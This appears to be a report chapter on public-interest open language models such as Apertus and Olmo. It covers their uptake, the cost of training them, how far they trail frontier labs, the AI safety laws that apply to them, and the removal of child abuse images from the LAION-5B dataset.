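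Apertus was poorly received at first. Within weeks of the launch, some users were calling it "unusable" and complaining that it got basic questions wrong. A year later, people had downloaded it more than four million times from Hugging Face. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knew of at least 70 outside organisations or projects that had used it, and more than 100 modified versions. He conceded that it was unclear how far the model's potential was turning into practical value.

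The best-documented use is in the canton of Ticino, whose administration translates between Italian, German, French, Spanish, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Many of its documents are confidential. Employees may use an online translator such as DeepL, but they must first remove any personal details by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes the replacement, which Artificialy built by training the smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, further on translation. The last stage of training used examples by human translators and human feedback. The canton installed the result in its own data centre and planned to try it first with about 100 employees who need translations every day.

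On Artificialy's own test, the small Apertus scored 90% before the extra training and 94% after it. The large Apertus scored 92% and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4%, apparently without extra training. Artificialy's work therefore moved the small model from slightly behind Llama Scout to ahead of it. However, Artificialy also made the tool, and it ran the test before the employees' trial began. The scores are a reason to try Apertus for translation, but a weak basis for calling it the best translator available.

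By September the canton had decided to move its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, and quality was only part of the reason. Privacy alone doesn't explain the switch either, because Artificialy's tool had previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral that can also run on a customer's own machines. Rudi Belotti, who manages user support at the canton's computing centre, told EPFL that full openness was another important reason. He said a public administration should use ethical software and could check where Apertus's training data came from. Binaghi said the needs of the canton's migration office matched Apertus's strengths almost perfectly.

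Other users have similar reasons. Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to help prepare a daily local briefing. EPFL reports that Bajour has also built a tool for searching years of cantonal parliament transcripts, which lets journalists compare what politicians said with what they later did. EPFL's own researchers have used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a framework for making fully open medical models. Nextcloud, which makes open-source software for file sharing and collaboration, chose Ai2's Olmo 3 on comparable grounds for AI that organisations can host themselves, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*. The German federal government uses Nextcloud, but its staff don't necessarily use Olmo.

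Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, reached a different decision. It tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions about the city by searching for relevant documents and passing them to a language model. Josef Kruckenberg, who runs the agency's generative AI projects, found that version 1.5 followed instructions better than version 1.0 and more readily declined to answer when it lacked information. It still trailed commercial models on the measure Liip considers most important, whether the sources support every part of an answer. "So far, we haven't used Apertus in client projects," he told Swissinfo, adding that it was too early to say how Liip might use version 1.5 with clients.

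Liip's objection concerns the same weakness as the benchmark scores, but in a form that matters more to a city. A resident who asks about parking permits has probably not read the source, so they are less likely to catch an invented detail than a translator who can check each sentence against the original. Apertus seems to do best where the task is narrow, the documents are sensitive, and someone can check the output.

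The software around the model can also determine whether it succeeds. In Liip's tests, an answer about Zurich's population was wrong partly because the search system had failed to pick out the newest figure. Tan and colleagues point out that open models in general are downloaded without the search tools, connections to other software, guaranteed availability and regular updates that a company's service includes.

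A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData supports this. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to make it into a working product. Asked what made open models difficult, 27% of 1,411 developers named the cost of hardware or computing, 24% named maintenance and updates, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Most of the popular open models come from companies, so developers who tried Apertus or Olmo might well complain about performance more often. But a public-interest developer that spent everything on a better model would still leave its users with the computing costs and the maintenance.

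### Supplying what others build on

Researchers who want to know how training data affects a model need the data, and often copies of the model from different stages of training. They can't replace a model that comes with these with a stronger one that doesn't. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of Pythia, which scientists have used to study how models memorise text and acquire new abilities. Those studies needed a set of models trained in the same way at several sizes, which Pythia could provide without being the best chatbot of 2023.

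Public-interest developers lead on openness. Artificial Analysis rates models for openness as well as ability, giving points for the weights, the data, the training method and the licences on each. Fourteen entries share the top openness rating of 89 out of 100, all from Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative or MBZUAI. They miss full marks only because reuse of their data requires attribution. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL comes next with 83. K2 Horizon is not among the 14, although older K2 models are.

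It is harder to tell whether many people use these models. Tan and colleagues compare monthly downloads in January 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, had 6 million, while Pythia had 900,000 and Olmo 3 7B had 170,000. LAION's CLAP, which matches sounds to written descriptions, had 14 million, more than twice as many as Llama.

A company's ageing model had about 35 times as many downloads as Olmo, one of the best fully open models of its size, which had been out for only two months. The comparison suggests that being first or filling a gap matters more than being new. Pythia was nearly three years old and had five times Olmo's downloads, and CLAP does a job that few other models do. Other programs probably use CLAP as a component and download it automatically, so many people who rely on it may never have heard of it.

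Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Hosting sites count requests for files, not the people who use them. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. The count also leaves out people who use a model through someone else's service or get a copy from another site. Apertus's four million downloads come to roughly 57,000 for each deployment that Lavrovsky knows about. There are surely others he hasn't heard of, but a great many of those downloads must be repeats, experiments or automated requests.

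Download totals for different projects are also hard to compare. Apertus averaged about 330,000 downloads a month in its first year, nearly twice as many as Olmo 3 7B had in January. But the Apertus total may cover several sizes and versions, while the Olmo figure covers a single model.

These developers also supply more than weights. Tan and colleagues write that libraries for testing models, such as EleutherAI's, have become standard tools in the industry. A researcher can use EleutherAI's library without downloading any of its models. When Google repeated the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, it needed Ai2's data and training recipe much more than the finished weights, so the work would have added almost nothing to Olmo's download count.

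## What a competitive model costs

A few published numbers are enough to estimate the computing that went into a model. The costs of staff, failed experiments and access to users are harder to estimate, and they account for much of the difference in spending between a public-interest developer and a leading company.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The usual rule for estimating training compute is:

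training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training text, and the rule gives the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. To predict one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on an earlier generation of Olmo, credits the rule to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

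A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those add to the computing required. Apertus 70B uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, so it needs about three times as much computing per token as Marin's mixture-of-experts model, which is much larger overall but uses only 23 billion per token.

The Swiss team trained Apertus 70B on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives:

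6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), counts the main operations separately and gets 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more. Most of the difference comes from comparing each token with the ones before it, which the rule leaves out. The difference hardly matters for a budget, but it could matter to a developer close to a legal threshold based on training compute.

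The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. This fits the team's measured speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, at which 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours. But the 6 million figure excludes crashes, downtime and early problems that slowed the machine. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the model again, with everything already set up and normal overheads included, would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

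The team received its computing time as a grant from the Swiss supercomputing centre, so the cost has to be estimated from rental prices. Ai2 uses $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the chips at the Swiss centre. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3 an hour for a similar chip. At $2 an hour, Apertus 70B would have cost $12 million by the lower count and nearly $18 million by the higher one.

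Olmo 3 32B was much cheaper. Ai2 trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main phase, which works out at about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the figure for Apertus. Ai2 reports that it took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, and puts the cost at $2.75 million. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training took nine. At the speed Ai2 measured, the main phase should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, but it took nearly a million, partly because of crashes and other engineering problems.

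### What a frontier model costs

The leading companies don't publish the cost of individual training runs, so any figure for a frontier model in 2026 is a guess based on their total spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5.

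Budgets have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year. If half of that goes to research and development, roughly the share Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's computing in 2025, Anthropic's research budget would be about $20 billion. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 10% to 23% of such spending at three companies, which would be $2 billion to $4.6 billion a year for Anthropic. It releases several models a year, so $1 billion for the largest is plausible, but this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

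| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.06 × 10²⁴ (main phase) | 1.4 million, with post-training | $2.75 million |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 6 million to 8.8 million | $12 million to $18 million |
| Largest frontier model, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Perhaps $1 billion |

A frontier training run therefore probably costs hundreds of times as much as Olmo 3 32B's. The companies also have far more chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s in 2025. If OpenAI could have used half of that to train Olmo 3 32B, the training would have taken less than two hours.

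### What the final run leaves out

The cost quoted for a model, such as $5.6 million for DeepSeek V3, usually covers only the final training run. Developers spend much more on the experiments they use to plan that run.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the computing used to develop both sizes of Olmo 3. Two of the three work at Ai2, so they had access to its records. The total was 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which the final runs used 1.49 million. The other 82% went to failed runs and to testing data mixtures and tuning settings. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing comes to almost $17 million for the whole project, compared with about $3 million for the final runs.

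In earlier work on simpler models, Morrison and other colleagues found that development took only about half the computing. The share rose because Ai2 added more stages of training, each with its own settings to test. Morrison and colleagues count at least six rounds of experiments for Olmo 3, compared with one for a model that is only pretrained. Development took 68.5% of the computing in pretraining, where the final run is very large, but more than 91% in every stage of post-training.

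Training a model to reason adds a lot to the cost. When Ai2 trained Olmo to reason by rewarding correct solutions, the model's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Generating them took about eight times as long as learning from them, so the chips used for learning were idle about three quarters of the time. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the version that answers directly. Including experiments, this kind of training took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, nearly as much as all the final runs combined.

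Preparing training data also takes computing time, even when the text itself is free. Ai2 used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training examples and discard the ones that were too easy. Adding these hours to the total would be misleading because Frontier's chips are less powerful than H100s. Ai2 publishes the resulting datasets, so other developers can skip some of this work.

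Salaries add to the cost. The Olmo 3 report lists nearly 70 authors. If 30 people worked on the project full time for a year and each cost Ai2 $300,000, that would add $9 million, three times the price of the final runs. The headcount and the cost per person are both assumptions, but a realistic budget would have to include something of this size.

After a model is released, someone has to pay for inference. A developer that only publishes weights can leave that cost to its users, but it then learns little about what they do with the model. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and it can use the answers they reject and the places where its agents get stuck to decide what to train next. Buying more chips doesn't make up for the lack of this information, so a developer without a popular service has to pay people for examples, find volunteers or generate examples with another model.

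### Whether copying is cheaper

A developer that follows the leaders should be able to skip some of their failed experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. If followers save on experiments, a larger share of their research computing should go to final training runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI.

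MiniMax fits the theory, but Z.ai looks much like OpenAI. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and drops to about 12% without those models. Ai2's share, measured in GPU-hours instead of dollars, was 18%, so it also experimented a lot for an institute well behind the frontier. With so few cases and such wide margins of error, the saving from copying could be real but small.

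Some ways of copying would also be awkward for a public institution. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A university that promises to publish its training data would find it hard to do the same in secret. Copying can also help the leaders. Epoch AI points out that large companies can copy small ones, especially if the small ones publish their models, and that researchers often leave universities for companies with more computing power.

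MiniMax and Z.ai are better guides to the cost of competing than Anthropic is. In the year or so that Denain and Wu examined, mostly before mid-2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. That is roughly eight to thirteen times the value of the computing behind Olmo 3, though the comparison isn't exact because both companies make several kinds of model. Z.ai has since produced GLM-5.3, presumably with a larger budget. In October 2026 it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. A public-interest developer would probably need at least $150 million a year for computing to keep up with companies like these, not counting salaries.

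### Whether falling costs will close the gap

A more hopeful argument is that small developers only need to wait, because AI is getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years.

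In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do the same for 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall in price. The average trend would give a fall of less than 50-fold over that period. The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and only about a threefold fall on another. All of these estimates show rapid change, but a developer shouldn't base its budget on the fastest one.

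*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. This is the cost to users of running a model, and it doesn't directly measure what a developer would spend to train a model that can reach that score.

Training has also improved. In Ai2's tests on a 2025 mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.9% and Olmo 3.1, at the same size, scored 78.1%. Ai2 also reports that Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. A public-interest developer with a fixed budget can therefore expect its models to get much better.

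That developer's competitors benefit from the same progress. If a dollar of training buys ten times as much next year, a company with $1 billion will still get a hundred times as much as a university with $10 million. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If Anthropic kept this up for two years while a public-interest developer's budget stayed flat, the ratio between their budgets would grow 16-fold.

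A 16-fold increase in spending doesn't make a model 16 times better, and the best techniques eventually spread, but the frontier has been moving quickly. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its general index of AI ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A developer that takes two years to reach today's frontier will have a very capable model, but it probably won't be competitive.

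Cheap inference can make a public model harder to justify. If a company sells last year's level of ability for a fraction of a cent per question, a free public model of the same quality saves its users very little. The public model has to offer something else, such as privacy or training data that people can check.

The argument is much stronger for jobs where the required quality stays the same. A translation of a tax letter that is good enough for Ticino today will still be good enough in 2030. Once a small model can do that job, the canton doesn't need to keep up with frontier models, and running the small model should keep getting cheaper.

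### What happened at Ai2

Ai2 has had to decide how far it can afford to compete. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, called the cost of open research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, "extraordinary". Ali Farhadi, the chief executive, left in March 2026. Hilf told GeekWire that the two had been discussing the change for about six months.

Hilf's reasoning fits the figures. Ai2's project with Nvidia and the National Science Foundation is worth $152 million over five years. That is large for a nonprofit, but Anthropic now spends as much on computing in about a day and a half.

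Hilf said, however, that every programme Ai2 planned for 2026 was fully funded and that work on Olmo would continue, alongside projects in climate, conservation and health. Clark said the mission was unchanged. The institute, which had about 200 staff when Farhadi left, has since released Olmicro and started pretraining a new Olmo.

Its engineers have also been adapting their training software to newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes experiments on four servers in July and speed tests on larger groups of the same machines. Each chip has more than three times the memory of the H100s that trained Olmo 3. The extra memory is particularly useful for a mixture of experts, because the chips have to hold all of the model's parameters, including the idle ones.

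Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, has also left Ai2. In *Farewell Ai2*, on Interconnects, he writes that fully open recipes for post-training are "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind. He sees both open and closed labs improving quickly with newer methods, such as training models to work as agents or having a stronger model correct a weaker one's attempts.

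Lambert, who worked at Ai2, thinks the institute reacted too slowly to the first reasoning models, even though it had already been doing similar work. It planned to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025 but didn't until November. After that, he never got another large post-training project started. He doesn't blame a lack of money, and says Ai2 still has plenty of resources for important research. He is more worried that many established scientists have moved to closed companies, often for far higher pay. He nearly joined one himself.

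Lambert hopes to work on open post-training next, so he has some reason to stress how much help it needs, but the figures from Morrison and colleagues support him. Experiments used more than 90% of the computing in Olmo 3's post-training, so a donor who paid for one large training run would do little to help open developers catch up. Open developers need enough computing to experiment all year, and researchers who stay long enough to use what they learn.

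## Which safety standards apply

Safety work draws on the same chips and salary budget as a public-interest developer's other work, so it matters which standards the developer has to meet. Some are laws, while others are promises to governments or policies that developers write for themselves. In late 2026, the law sets requirements for most public-interest developers' training data but hardly any for their models' dangerous abilities.

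### Data, behaviour and dangerous abilities

Data rules limit what a developer may collect and train on. Copyright law protects authors, privacy law protects people whose details appear online, and criminal law bans images of child sexual abuse. These laws apply to models of any size, and a developer can break any of them before anyone uses its model.

Behaviour rules concern how a finished model treats its users, such as whether it encourages self-harm or invents an answer about someone's benefits. Developers write many of these rules themselves, though courts may set some. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The suits allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. A developer that only publishes a model's weights has no users of its own, so most of the checking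 falls to whoever builds a service on the model.

Rules on dangerous abilities cover models that could help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. For example, the New York State Senate's text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act addresses the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Such rules usually apply only to models above a certain size or level of ability.

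### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on dangerous abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. For biological weapons, a framework might work like this:

1. The developer sets a threshold, such as being able to give a novice enough help to produce a known pathogen.
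2. Before release, it tests whether the model has reached the threshold. The testers have to try hard to draw the ability out, because a careless test can miss it.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and guard the weights against theft.
4. Someone with the authority to stop the release decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

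Filters and protection against theft do little for a developer that is about to publish its model's weights. If the model reaches a threshold for a dangerous ability, the developer can try to remove that ability, perhaps by retraining without the dangerous material, or it can keep the weights private, which defeats much of the developer's purpose.

Of the public-interest developers, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has come closest to having a framework. It was one of 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the only public-interest developer listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to publish their risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. They also promised not to develop or release a model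 if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024), the institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called it a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it would keep its models open-source.

The institute missed the deadline. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories that had not published a framework. All twelve frameworks on the list came from companies. METR mainly tracked companies, so it could have overlooked a university's policy, but there is no sign that Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative or OpenEuroLLM has one.

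Many competitors of nonprofit and public developers don't have a full safety framework either. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, graded nine companies in July 2026 and urged DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral to publish full frameworks. All four release open-weight models.

Having a safety framework doesn't guarantee much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks and found their commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practices of all the others would score 54%. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model came near a red line. A public-interest developer wouldn't gain much by copying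 one of these frameworks, but it could still use the four steps.

### Where the legal lines fall

Lawmakers can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, so most use training compute as a stand-in. The Swiss team calculated that training Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which falls between the two compute thresholds in European law.

| Rule | Where the line is | Position of Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
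| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP | 67 times the line, so the act applies, with relief for open-source models |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | About two thirds of the line, so the extra duties don't apply |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | About a fifteenth of the line, so not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | About a fifteenth of the line, so not covered |
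| US federal review | A classified test of abilities | Almost certainly not covered |

### What European law requires

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including as a download. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

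Apertus is exempt from three of these five duties because its weights are public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. The Swiss team doesn't need a European representative or either set of documentation. It has needed the copyright policy and the training-data summary since releasing Apertus, a month after the rules took effect in August 2025. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

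A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify for the relief, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A university that barred commercial use of its model as a precaution would therefore have more paperwork than one that let anyone use it. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) also describes full or partial exemptions for models developed for research. The Swiss team would be unwise to rely on these exemptions, because it encourages companies to build products on Apertus.

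Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Renting the chips for Apertus 70B's main training run would also have cost about €15 million.

*Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), calls Apertus the only large language model that fully complies with the AI Act and local data protection laws. The academy's expert for the article works at ETH Zurich, which helped build the model, so this is closer to a self-assessment than a regulator's finding. It is also doubtful that Apertus is the only compliant model, because there are other fully open models, and a fully open developer that publishes its data has already done most of the work for the training data summary that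 the Act requires.

Teams that adapt Apertus take on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, and then only for their own changes. For Apertus 70B, a third is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what Ai2 used for the main training phase of Olmo 3 32B.

The next Apertus could cross the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a model of the same size would reach the threshold after about 22 trillion. The team would then lose its open-source exemptions and have to notify the Commission within two weeks. It would also have to test the model against attacks, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, though protection from theft makes little sense for a file that anyone can download.

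A developer that crosses the threshold can also argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The developer of a model about two years behind the frontier should have a strong case. One user of Apertus 1.0 judged it to be about that far behind.

### What American law requires

California's and New York's laws use the same thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, both laws cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP and treat a developer as large if its revenue was over $500 million in the previous year. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

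Under the New York act, large developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. A developer that crosses the compute threshold but has less revenue has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The clause on fines mentions only large developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

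A nonprofit with a frontier-sized model and a modest income could therefore operate in New York without any framework. This is unlikely to happen soon, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $180 million to $270 million at the rental prices used for Apertus 70B. That is more than the total funding for Ai2's five-year project with Nvidia and the National Science Foundation.

The New York act also exempts accredited universities in the state that are doing academic research, as well as Empire AI, a New York consortium. California's law has no such exemption, so neither law would exempt Stanford as a university. EPFL and ETH Zurich wouldn't qualify for New York's university exemption, but the New York act might not cover them, because it applies to individuals, companies and "nongovernmental" organisations, and both are Swiss federal institutions.

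President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 about early government access to the most capable models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a classified set of tests, with the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Taking part is voluntary, and developers don't need the government's approval to release a model, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

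The largest companies may not feel they have a choice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration, but OpenAI's experience supports its argument.

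Open models seem to be exempt from the US review of frontier models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it wouldn't apply to open-source or open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by US companies. The difference hardly matters for Apertus, which is far less capable than the most advanced models, but it could matter to a Swiss or Emirati developer that caught up with them. Stanford HAI reported in August that the administration was considering similar scrutiny for Chinese open models.

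Few people can check which account is right. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework at the start of August and showed it to selected technology companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still secret in mid-October. Without access to it, a nonprofit that wanted to meet the federal standard voluntarily would not know what to test for.

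### Whether weaker models need lighter standards

All these laws set lighter requirements for weaker models. New York's act explicitly calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Testing a model well for weapons risks takes specialists and chips, which leaves a small institute with less money for everything else. If the model plainly can't help with a weapon, that money is largely wasted. Someone planning a cyberattack would also get more help from Kimi K3.1 Pro than from Apertus, because Kimi is far more capable and is free to download.

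The argument is convincing for dangerous abilities that a model really lacks, but a model can be weak at some tasks and strong at others. Olmo 3.1 failed at command-line work, so it is unlikely to carry out a cyberattack by itself. Yet it came close to the experts' score on difficult science questions. Those questions don't measure whether a model can help with weapons, but the score is high enough that Ai2 shouldn't treat poor results on office work as evidence that the model is harmless in biology. A developer needs to run at least a cheap test for each danger.

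New York's law also gives little support to the point about Kimi. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model, so a developer above the compute threshold couldn't excuse its model on the grounds that another model gives the same help.

Data rules should be equally strict for less capable models. A model that is bad at mathematics can still reveal a patient's address it has memorised, and a collection of child abuse images is illegal whatever model is trained on it. Smaller developers may find it harder to pay for the checks, but that is a reason to give them money or shared tools, since the people in the data are owed the same protection whoever the developer is.

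When a model advises citizens, lower ability is a reason for stricter standards. Liip found unsupported answers from Apertus, so a city that used it to explain benefits would need to check more answers than with a better model, or limit the service to questions the city had already tested. The developer can help by publishing Apertus's error rates for such tasks in each language, though no law described here requires this.

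Even for dangerous abilities, the case for lighter standards holds only while the models stay weak. Olmo's mathematics scores rose steeply between versions of the same size. If weapons-related abilities improve the same way, a model could become dangerous while staying well below every compute threshold. European law allows for this because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP and must adjust the threshold when technology changes. New York's act fixes its threshold, although the state's new AI office can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028.

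Public-interest developers can adopt safety standards before lawmakers require them. METR's *Published company policies* mentions an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, offered as an illustration, not a recommendation. A short version for Ai2 or the Swiss team could name a few cheap tests to run before each release, and the scores at which the team would bring in specialists or hold back the weights. It would be best to agree on those scores before training starts, because deciding to keep the model private will be much harder once the team has used months of donated computing and promised a release date.

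## Safety work on the training data

Anyone can retrain a published model until it stops refusing harmful requests, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that safety training alone couldn't keep dangerous information in Apertus out of reach. They also filtered the text before training the model on it. A developer has to filter its data only once, usually for a small fraction of the cost of training, and every copy of the model keeps both the benefits and the mistakes of that filtering.

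### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known mistake involved LAION-5B, a huge dataset of image links from the nonprofit LAION. David Thiel, who led the Stanford Internet Observatory's investigation of the dataset, told Tech Policy Press that an outside party had contacted the watchdog group in 2023 after finding problematic images in the dataset and failing to get anyone to act. According to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers had until recently thought that image generators produced abusive pictures of children by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and innocent photographs. The investigation pointed to a simpler explanation, that developers had trained the generators on real abuse images.

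The researchers had to find the images without looking at them. They relied mainly on hashes, short codes that a program computes from image files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also recognises copies that someone has resized or slightly altered. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used both kinds. To find images that weren't on any list, it also searched for images very similar to the known ones and used classifiers, programs that estimate how likely an image is to be abusive.

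The Stanford Internet Observatory team reported the suspected abuse images it found to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed them where it could, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts validated 1,008. That is about one validated image for every 5.8 million links in the dataset.

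LAION (2023) withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before Stanford published its report. It pointed out that it had built its own filters for illegal material before releasing anything. It later complained that it had learned of the report from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the images for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, since LAION could have acted sooner with a private warning. But withdrawing the dataset could have only a limited effect, because LAION-5B was a list of links to images on other people's websites, and many developers already had copies of the list.

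The clean-up took eight months. LAION (2024) obtained about 16 million hashes from child-protection groups in Britain and Canada, and more from Thiel. It had computed hashes for its own images in early 2023 to stop anyone from secretly swapping in different pictures. This let it compare the lists without opening any links. It found 2,236 matches, including all 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed, and removed them. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

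LAION then released two versions of the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B. For the first, it used a classifier and a list of suspicious words to remove another 65 million links, about 1% of the original. For the second, it removed most of the pornography as well, 176 million links or about 3%. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the links that LAION removed. Because millions of those links were harmless, the comparison doesn't reveal which ones lead to abuse images.

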